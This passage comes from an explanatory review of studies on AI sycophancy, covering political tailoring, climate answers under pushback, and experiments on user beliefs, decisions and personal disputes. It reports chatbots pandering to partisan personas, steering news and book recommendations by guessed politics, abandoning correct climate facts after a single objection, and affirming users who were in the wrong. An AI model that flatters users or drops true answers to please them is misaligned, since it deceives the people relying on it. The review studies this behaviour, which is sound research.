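The figure also depends on the simulated users' instructions. The researchers told them to debate the chatbot and persuade it to change its position. If a simulated user decided it had succeeded, it ended the chat with a codeword, and the researchers counted the conversation as agreement. It used a different codeword if it gave up. One passing concession could therefore end the chat and count as agreement before the chatbot had a chance to qualify it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply independently has a 10% chance of sounding like agreement. The chance that at least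 one of 15 replies does so is then 79%.

The simulated user also judged whether the chatbot had agreed, and its temperament may have affected that judgment. Bisbee and colleagues write that confrontational users drew the most pandering, but their breakdown of the codewords appears to show the opposite. Agreement ranged from 50% to 89% across the confrontational personas and from 68% to 98% across the sympathetic ones. A confrontational user may be slower to accept that the chatbot has come to agree.

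Many of the personas' opinions were also reasonable. The right-wing populist believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal believed that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself or saying anything false. So a high rate of agreement with users on opposite sides is weaker evidence of pandering than it seems.

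Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had drifted towards the chatbots, which would also have looked like convergence. Using an AI judge, they found that the users rarely softened their positions and almost never abandoned them. They accept that their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would, so the results are probably an upper limit.

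### What changed for the partisans, and what did not

After the arguments, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbots factual questions worded the same way for every persona. These questions give better evidence than the codewords. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" more than 85% of the time after talking to a liberal or centrist, but only 60–70% of the time after talking to the right-wing populist. Its softer answers typically mentioned concerns or allegations, then added that investigations had found no evidence.

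The other answers varied less. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming showed no political pattern, and it almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good. Grok's answers to both questions varied only slightly.

The chatbots also rated, from 0 to 100, how confident people can be that humans cause global warming, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The ratings shifted with the user's politics, but Grok's average stayed above about 92 for climate, 80 for the elections and 96 for vaccines, whichever persona it had talked to. The share of its answers that expressed complete confidence varied more. These shifts are in answers about facts, but they are small and weaken true claims without reversing them. The simulated users had just argued about elections and vaccines, so the chatbots may have been reacting to the argument rather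 than to the kind of person who made it.

The assistants' choice of sources changed much more. Grok gave 60% of its recommendations of left-wing news outlets to the progressive persona and 3% to the populist. It gave 2% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the progressive and 52% to the populist. An even spread would have given each persona 20%. ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations, although it recommended liberal and centrist outlets more widely than Grok did. Reading other sources will protect Carl less if the assistant also chooses those sources.

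The chatbots' recommendations on other subjects suggest that they had formed a picture of the person rather than just repeating opinions. The personas had argued about politics, not food, yet 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants went to the progressive. Its recommendations of American restaurants, bars and pizzerias showed little pattern. The right-wing populist received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of books by George Orwell, and the progressive received 98% of Grok's recommendations of books by Naomi Klein, a left-wing writer. Such guesses may be harmless when the subject is restaurants, but they could also affect which studies of gun laws Carl hears about.

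The campaign group Global Witness reported similar guesses about climate change in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), which describes chatbots that steered some invented users towards people who deny climate science. According to The Nerve, the group also found that chatbots gave climate-denial content to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and COVID-19. A chatbot that responds this way has guessed a user's view of climate change from their doubts about vaccines.

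This seems to conflict with Bisbee and colleagues' finding that Grok mentioned natural causes of warming in fewer than a fifth of its answers, even to right-wing personas. The type of request may partly explain the difference. A question about the main cause of warming has one well-established answer, while a request for people to follow or articles to read gives the chatbot much more choice.

### Wording in real conversations

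Bisbee and colleagues also looked for tailoring in about 838,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Few users stated their politics. After searching several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers had found 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative.

They therefore compared vocabulary. American conservatives are more likely to say "illegal immigrant" and "death tax", and liberals "undocumented worker" and "estate tax". Using 60 such pairs, the researchers scored each side of a conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political slant.

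Across 7,674 political conversations, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher when the user's score was 1 point higher. The figure was the same after the researchers controlled for topic, so the link is not just due to some topics attracting both conservative users and conservative terms. It rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person. ChatGPT's answers therefore seem to have depended on the user's wording in each conversation rather than on a fixed impression of the user. In most of these conversations, ChatGPT had little other information about the user.

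This is mainly a change of tone. An answer that uses "death tax" can contain the same facts as one that uses "estate tax", and people often reuse each other's words to be understood. The conversations also involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Still, loaded terms can imply part of an argument, and Carl might take them as a sign that the assistant is on his side.

### Climate facts under push-back

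None of these controlled tests shows assistants regularly reversing a well-established fact because of who the user is, though assistants do reverse such facts when users object. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on this, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye. The report covers up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

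*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that AI models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. In one part of the study, users repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models. The models' accuracy then fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

*All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (IBTimes UK, 2026) means by its headline that every model agreed with a false claim at least once, not that each model abandoned every correct answer. If the models began with about 90% of their answers correct, a fall of 35 points would still leave more than half correct.

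This is a much larger change in a factual answer than any that Bisbee and colleagues found, even though their simulated users were committed partisans. The likely reason is that those users never disputed ChatGPT's answer on global warming, although it had plenty of evidence of their politics. On the exam questions that Kelley and Riedl used, a challenge also changed the models' answers, while a profile made no systematic difference. Carl is therefore more likely to get a false answer by arguing with his assistant than by letting it know his party.

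Identity may still matter indirectly. If Carl disputes unwelcome answers more readily than welcome ones to protect his group's view, an assistant that gives in to everyone will end up confirming what his group believes, even without a user profile.

Basic climate science is also an easier subject than gun laws. InternetUA reports that the best models were right 88–96% of the time on basic facts but only 71–77% when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. Questions about concealed carry are more like the harder task, because the answer depends on weighing studies that disagree. A model that is unsure may also defer to the user more easily, though the climate figures don't test this.

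Some differences between groups of users may not come from tailoring. In the same study, accuracy was above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese but 78.3% in Swahili, probably because models are trained on less Swahili text. Speakers of different languages can therefore get conflicting answers even if the model does not adjust its answers to please them.

Carl would not need to be very persistent to get a different answer. About 80% of the models' surrenders came after the first objection.

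## Experiments on political beliefs after talking to an assistant

Tests of assistants' answers show what an assistant might tell Carl, but not whether he would believe it. To find out, researchers ask people for their opinions, have them talk to either a more agreeable or a less agreeable assistant, and then ask for their opinions again.

### Three experiments with agreeable chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments of this kind with 3,285 people in all. Hedrih (2026) describes how they worked in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their views, some with a version instructed to question their views, and some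 with the baseline assistant. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the chat. In the second experiment, 1,019 participants used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones reduced both extremity and certainty. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbots raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable ones lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. An increase of 2.68 points would move someone from 80 to just under 83 on a 100-point scale. But the changes followed a single short chat about subjects on which most Americans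 have already heard plenty of arguments.

The baseline assistant did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This is the most relevant comparison for ordinary users, since commercial assistants are not instructed to affirm everyone's politics. The baseline may still have had a small effect, because with about 270 people in each group, the experiment could detect a change of 2.7 points but might easily have missed a change of 1 point. The baseline assistant also had no profile of the person it was talking to, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile made every model they tested more agreeable.

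People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and consistently chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds followed instructions to side with or against the user, so people noticed the slant mainly when it went against them. Unlike the suspicious user in Chandra and colleagues' model, they did not treat constant agreement as a warning sign.

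People can find it hard to spot a chatbot's political slant, even when it opposes their own views. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), people checked facts with chatbots that either matched or opposed their politics. They rated the opposing chatbots as further from their own politics, but their ratings of the two kinds overlapped a good deal.

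The agreeable chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. One-sided facts about gun control can't explain this, because they have no bearing on a participant's intelligence. This looks like wish-driven belief, but a chatbot that affirms someone's views may well call them thoughtful, and a person who trusts the chatbot could treat that praise as evidence about themselves.

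### One-sided facts and flattery

An agreeable assistant gives users reasons for their view and makes them feel good about holding it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two effects in their third experiment, which involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only validated or challenged the user. The experiment had no baseline assistant.

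People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. People enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. So telling someone that their view of gun laws is wise would please them without changing their opinion much, while giving them a list of studies that support it would strengthen it.

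The comparison is limited because some of the difference between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots comes from unwelcome facts moderating people's views, not from welcome facts hardening them. In Iyer's figures, the disagreeable chatbot's effect was almost as large as the agreeable one's. To measure how much harm one-sided facts do, a developer would need to compare them with a balanced set.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) separated information from flattery more cleanly, in a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers randomly gave people AI search results that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information was therefore unrelated to people's existing views, and flattering results were no more likely than neutral ones to support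 those views.

Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting. Flattery had a smaller but statistically significant effect. This differs a little from Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation without facts did not change how extreme people's views were, possibly because many people had no firm opinion about ranked-choice voting, so even a weak influence could change their attitudes. People who already knew about the system were less affected by both biased information and flattery, so the effects would probably be smaller for gun control.

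In the same experiment, people who believed that machines are generally objective were more susceptible to biased content, but people who already trusted AI were less susceptible. Perhaps people who trust AI also use it more and have seen it make mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied the views of 616 British participants on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked aloud about the question with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position. All participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

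| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in opinion compared with control |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| No position | −0.37 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

An AI judge classed 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, meaning that the model avoided any real challenge to the user or softened it until little was left. People still moved, on average, towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, and those who initially disagreed with that view moved more. The estimates imply a shift of about 0.7 points for someone who started three points on the "too far" side of the centre, and almost none for someone three points on the other side. If the flattery had determined people's opinions, they should instead have become surer of what they already thought.

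So an assistant can flatter a person and still talk them out of their opinion. This also suggests why a baseline assistant might not change how extreme people's views are on average. If the assistant favours the same political side with everyone, it will pull some people towards the middle and may push others towards the extremes.

Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, although people felt better and more in agreement with the model after sycophantic conversations. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The margin of error was about half a point, which is larger than the whole effect of the model without a position. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment provides stronger evidence because it varied validation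 directly.

### An accurate assistant that people like less

Training on users' ratings would do little harm if people judged assistants mainly by how well they inform them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared what people approve of with how reliably an assistant sticks to a right answer. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four *personas*, or styles of behaviour set by instructions. The accuracy-first persona (called "objective" in the paper) judged claims on their merits and changed its position only for new evidence or a good reason, and was also meant to stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona supported the user and raised problems gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no added persona instructions.

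Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through automated tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept different answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. At the end, 81.9% of the accuracy-first persona's answers were right, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. All the personas scored between 53% and 54.5% on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the gap came from how readily they changed their answers, not from differences in knowledge.

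Next, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the personas: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion. The table shows these results alongside those of the automated test, which had no participants.

| Persona | Right after pressure (automated test) | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
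|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first persona lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. They still rated it fairly well, at about 3.7 on average. But a developer who chose between these assistants by their ratings would reject the one that best withstood pressure. That developer would also have little reason to make the baseline more sycophantic, because neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher. The baseline already tended to agree with users. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, while an even-handed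 model would do so about half the time.

The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about what governments and companies should do and often had no right answer. People may have disliked the accuracy-first persona for contradicting them on a matter of opinion, or for its tone. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so they could not separate the two effects. A more tactful assistant that still held to the evidence might narrow the gap in ratings.

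The personas did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. That doesn't contradict Rathje and colleagues, because the count includes changes in either direction. The share of opinions that moved away from neutral is a closer measure of attitude extremity, and it was about 9 percentage points lower with the accuracy-first persona than with the baseline. But with roughly 150 discussions per persona, the margin of error is about 10 points. An experiment with only about 50 people per persona could easily miss effects as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

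Confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first persona, in about 20 discussions compared with about 5 for the baseline. This result is uncertain because the overall difference between personas narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Drops in confidence also did not become steadily rarer as the personas became more agreeable, since they were more common with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline. On average, confidence rose with all four personas, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come simply from spending several minutes on a subject, and the experiment had no control group that did so without an assistant.

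### Beliefs that can be checked

Support for gun control or a plastics ban depends on values as well as facts. Carl could become more opposed to gun control without changing his estimate of how concealed-carry laws affect the homicide rate. Most of these experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about how people's beliefs on contested facts change.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, asked people how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the topics, with the other two as a comparison. In the main trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Researching a topic slightly increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by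 about the same amount with either tool.

In a separate study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people believed true and false statements. This is the best evidence here that agreeable assistants may not spread false beliefs about politics, and it seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results.

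Both can be right, because average belief can stay the same while people move apart. Suppose half of the participants lean towards a false claim about immigration and half lean against it. If an agreeable assistant moves the believers up by half a point and the doubters down by half a point, the average doesn't change, but the two groups end up a full point further apart. Luettgau and colleagues also measured what they called extremism, by counting how often people crossed the centre of the scale. This would miss someone who went from 6 to 7 on a seven-point scale, though an agreeable assistant might cause just that kind of change. They also put the centre at 3.5 instead of 4, the middle of a scale from 1 to 7, so people who chose the neutral answer counted as agreeing.

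The study also could not rule out small average effects. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only effects within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Two conditions count as practically the same only if the whole uncertainty interval fits inside that range, but the interval for the instructed chatbots ran from −0.06 to 0.12, past both ends. The interval for chatbots against search engines was wider still.

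Luettgau and colleagues' comparison with search engines helps interpret the feminism experiment. Researching a topic moved people towards progressive views equally whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A shift to the left after talking to an AI may therefore come from the available information or the particular questions the researchers asked, rather than from a slant in the model.

Conversations with an assistant can correct some factual beliefs. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people estimated what supporters of the other party think, then spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of that party. Their estimates became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and more accurate beliefs went together with warmer feelings towards the other side. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports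 that dialogues with AI reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory they find credible. These experiments test beliefs about claims that are true or false. *Just the Facts* also uses a claim each participant actually holds, which a test of agreeable assistants needs. But the experiments mostly show what an assistant can do when it gives people information that conflicts with their beliefs.

Conversations with ordinary assistants don't necessarily reduce partisan disagreement. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models and compared the changes in their attitudes with those from deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public discusses an issue after receiving balanced information. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The conversations also changed people's attitudes, but the study found no evidence that they narrowed the gap.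 The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If this result holds up, discussion with other people may be part of the reason deliberative polls narrow the gap.

### Identity or ordinary learning

If an agreeable chatbot makes a user more certain about concealed carry, the user may be protecting their identity or simply learning from one-sided evidence. Rathje and colleagues found that facts matter more than validation, but either explanation could account for that. Kunda argues that people who want to believe something still need reasons they find plausible, so facts should matter to them too.

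Experiments on less partisan subjects suggest that ordinary learning is enough to produce much of the effect. Biased information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a little-known policy, and in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* the baseline assistant made people more confident in wrong guesses about a number puzzle. These results don't rule out an extra effect of identity on beliefs about gun laws.

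In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who first read that ChatGPT may be politically biased were less persuaded by a conversation with it. The researchers considered two explanations. People might discount a source they think is unreliable, which takes little effort, or the warning might stir their party loyalty and make them argue back. The researchers looked at how much people wrote and had a model compare transcripts for signs of resistance. They concluded that the pattern best fitted the second explanation, motivated reasoning.

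This result is suggestive, but a warning of bias also gives an open-minded person a good reason to be sceptical. Someone who wants the right answer might well respond to the warning by arguing back to test the assistant's claims. The warning has the same weakness as a party label, because it changes both how much people trust the assistant and how threatened they feel.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied the chatbot's apparent party separately from the position it took. Comparing a Republican chatbot with a Democratic one that argues for the same policy separates the effect of the party from that of the position. As the paper's title indicates, chatbots that broke with what people expected of their party reduced polarization. The outcomes included hostility between the parties and how far apart people thought they were, but not beliefs about contested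 facts. A position that goes against a speaker's party may also be more credible, since the speaker has less to gain from it.

A researcher could avoid this problem by repeating Thaler's experiment on trust in news with an assistant as the source of the messages. If people trusted the assistant more when its answer suited their party, that would be better evidence of a political motive than a change in their support for gun control.

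A planned trial has some of these features. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, which researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po registered in 2026, gives people 40 multiple-choice questions and shows them an AI's answers to 30. The questions concern either English usage and mathematics or political and social misperceptions. Participants have a financial incentive to say honestly how likely each AI answer is to be correct, and they also give it a star rating. The trial would therefore measure accuracy and approval on the same answers, which Naveed and Fain could not do. It would still have to account for prior beliefs, because people bring different expectations to questions about immigration than to questions about grammar.

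### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments measured opinions only immediately after a conversation. The effects of a correction can last. Frantzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Costello and others in which a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effects of agreement may not last, because an agreeable assistant may only remind people of familiar arguments, while a correction gives them information they had not heard or had ignored.

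Repeated use could matter more than any single chat. If each conversation added 2.68 points and nothing faded, someone who started at 70 on a 100-point scale would reach 100 after 12 conversations. If each effect disappeared within a day, the same person talking to the assistant once a week would stay at about 70. Both are extreme cases, and in real use the arguments would also start to repeat.

Longer studies have so far measured outcomes other than changes in belief. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations, but they studied how the context changed the models' answers, not the students' beliefs. Penn State quotes Calacci, a researcher on that study, as saying that the benefits and risks of long interactions with like-minded models are not yet known. Ibrahim and seven colleagues (2026) studied effects on people's relationships in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction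 feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Most participants who could choose between styles of AI response preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. That preference could keep Carl coming back to an agreeable assistant, even if a single conversation with it barely changes his mind.

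## Experiments on decisions and personal disputes

People also ask assistants how to invest their savings and whether they owe a relative an apology. Two large experiments on questions like these seem to contradict each other. In one, talking to an assistant that tended to agree with people moved them away from their first inclination. In the other, talking to such an assistant made people more certain they were right and less willing to make peace.

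### Thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment that John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University ran in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions drawn at random from a list of 30. They might split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, choose how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or estimate someone's tax bill. Most of the decisions could affect participants' earnings. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists so that they could not pick ones that would favour a particular result.

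Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first talked for about three minutes with either a baseline assistant or a version told to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat opened with a ready-made message stating the person's leaning, which most people sent unchanged. The chat therefore nearly always showed which answer the person would like.

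The baseline assistant favored the choice the user was leaning toward. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for or against the choices and had an AI judge record which ones came up. The baseline assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

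Yet the conversations brought people's choices closer together. In the giving task, for example, people who lean towards giving a lot usually give more than people who lean towards giving little. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap for every task in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's choices normally vary. The gap averaged 1.03 without a conversation and 0.81 after a chat with the baseline assistant, about a fifth less. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened by a marginally significant amount in one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee.

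The average fall of 0.22 is somewhat inflated because three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying them. Someone who already leans towards cooperating cannot move further that way, so a conversation can only leave the choice unchanged or reverse it. When the researchers replaced these three choices with ratings of how certain people were, the average fall shrank to 0.14, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

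The more agreeable assistant removed nearly all of this effect. The changes below are in standard deviations and compare each assistant with no conversation.

| | Baseline assistant | More agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations on the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people's choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between people's confidence in each direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, where there was a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
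| Certainty, where there was no right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more agreeable assistant made people surer that the best choice lay on the side they had first leaned towards, but it did not push their choices further apart than they would have been without a conversation.

The harm from agreeableness may also depend on the model. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. The more agreeable version of GPT-4o still narrowed the gap between choices by 0.12, while the more agreeable GPT-5.2 did not narrow it. Perhaps the newer model followed the instruction more thoroughly, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

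### What researchers had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers recruited through the mailing lists of societies for experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly expected the baseline assistant to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that, if it was, it would push people's choices further apart. The assistant actually brought choices closer together and its sycophancy weakened this effect, a combination that only six of the researchers predicted.

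Most of these experts predicted the wrong direction, but on average they did not expect a large effect. The 110 who made predictions for individual tasks expected the gap to widen by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. They expected more widening in tasks with a moral side (0.13) than in the others (0.06). The baseline assistant did narrow the gap less in the moral tasks, although that difference could be due to chance.

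The survey suggests that much of the worry over amplification rests on intuition. Specialists in several fields inferred that an assistant that mostly agrees with people would entrench their views in these tasks.

### Whether information outweighs flattery

The researchers' explanation is that flattery pushes people towards their first inclination, but the baseline assistant's useful information moves them away from it more strongly. People who lean towards an option have probably already thought of reasons for it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to them and therefore to change their mind.

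When 62% of the considerations supported the user's side, people still moved away from it, so the opposing considerations must have counted at least 1.6 times as much as the supporting ones (62 divided by 38). At 77%, choices hardly moved, which suggests that opposing considerations counted about three times as much. These rough estimates assume that people simply add up the considerations they hear and that nothing else in the conversation affects them.

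Several results support the explanation. On the seven tasks that had a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the baseline assistant. The share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than the assistant's flattery did, which fits the finding of Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts affect political attitudes more than validation does. People who had misunderstood the task at first also moderated their choices more (0.36, compared with 0.19 for everyone else), as expected if they had more to learn, though this difference could be due to chance.

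Conlon and Schwardmann also point to the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the assistant informative. This is weaker evidence, because reassurance can evidently make people feel certain without making them better informed. On tasks without a right answer, certainty rose significantly more with the more agreeable assistant, which gave people more one-sided considerations. On tasks with a right answer, the evidence that this assistant improved accuracy was also weaker. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its reduction in errors fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

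Extra thinking time is another possible cause, because participants who did not chat made their decisions immediately. The researchers reply that choices did not shift further toward moderation on tasks where people took longer, and that chats with the more agreeable assistant were just as long but had almost no effect. Time therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it if three minutes of thought makes people more moderate and an agreeable assistant cancels the benefit. A group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from the assistant.

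People might also have become more moderate with a sycophantic assistant because they noticed the flattery and reacted against it. But then the more agreeable assistant should have moderated them even more, and it did the opposite.

### From household finance to gun laws

None of the 30 tasks was about a fact that divides political groups. In the closest one, participants rated how strongly they supported a proposed law that would raise every American household's income by $5,000 but also cause 10% inflation. Participants read that Democrats and Republicans had written the bill together, so Nora and Carl would have had no party position to defend. An assistant could also help with the arithmetic, since $5,000 covers a 10% price rise only for households that spend $50,000 a year or less.

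The baseline assistant did not significantly widen the gap between supporters and opponents of this law, but only about 500 people saw this task, and they were split among three conditions. By a rough calculation from the precision of the overall result, the margin of error for a single task is about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect. The policy task therefore cannot show whether the assistant helped, did harm or made no difference.

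Combining the eight moral tasks, which include the policy question, gives a more precise result. The baseline assistant narrowed the gap between choices by 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.14. The more agreeable assistant widened it by 0.08, with a similar margin. On moral questions alone, the experiment does not establish that an ordinary assistant moderates people, although it makes a large polarizing effect unlikely.

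The information-based explanation gives a reason to expect less moderation on gun laws. Few participants had thought about how to divide 100 hours of training between two horses, so a single overlooked point could change their answer. Carl has argued about guns for years and has heard most of the case against his view. If those arguments are no longer new to him, they might count only as much as the arguments in his favour, and the same 62% mixture would push him further towards his own side. If he also discounts unwelcome evidence to protect his identity, it would push him further still.

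The political experiments fit this pattern loosely, since Rathje and colleagues' baseline assistant left attitudes roughly as extreme as before. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's identity or ego is involved. An assistant could still moderate Carl's view by citing studies he hadn't seen, which is more likely for a narrow question about homicide rates than for gun control in general.

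### Disputes in which the user may be at fault

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts with friends, partners and relatives. People in such conflicts may want to keep seeing themselves as decent and reasonable, whether or not any group is watching. The risk here is therefore wishful thinking rather than identity-protective cognition.

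The study, published in *Science*, includes three experiments with 2,405 Americans in all. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. One was a man who had told his family about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that either approved of what the person had done or condemned it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a polite, sympathetic assistant that either approved of their actions or condemned them. The approving assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the condemning assistant had the opposite instructions.

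The table shows how much higher or lower people's average ratings were with approval than with condemnation, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Imagined dispute (second experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also examined the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of people who had received condemnation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This analysis was exploratory, but the difference appeared in what people wrote as well as in their ratings.

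Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these judgments, although people trusted the supposed human more. In the live chats, the approving assistant seldom discussed how the other person might see things, while the condemning one often did. Leaving out the other person's view may therefore have affected people's judgments more than the assistant's tone did.

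People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the approving assistant more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. They did not seem to see it as biased. In comments after the live chats, 7% of people who had talked to the approving assistant called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the condemning one, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

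### What "49% more often" means

Before these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people who give advice. Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This could mean that the models' rate was 49% higher in relative terms or 49 percentage points higher.

The published figure of 49% is a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of clear verdicts. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%, but the preprint's figures for individual models run from 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate, or more than twice as often. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports the gap in percentage points, with a range of 38 to 55 across the 11 models. The models also endorsed the user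 in 51% of the Reddit disputes and for 47% of a set of statements about harmful or irresponsible behaviour. Averaging these two figures with the 48-point gap gives about 49, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

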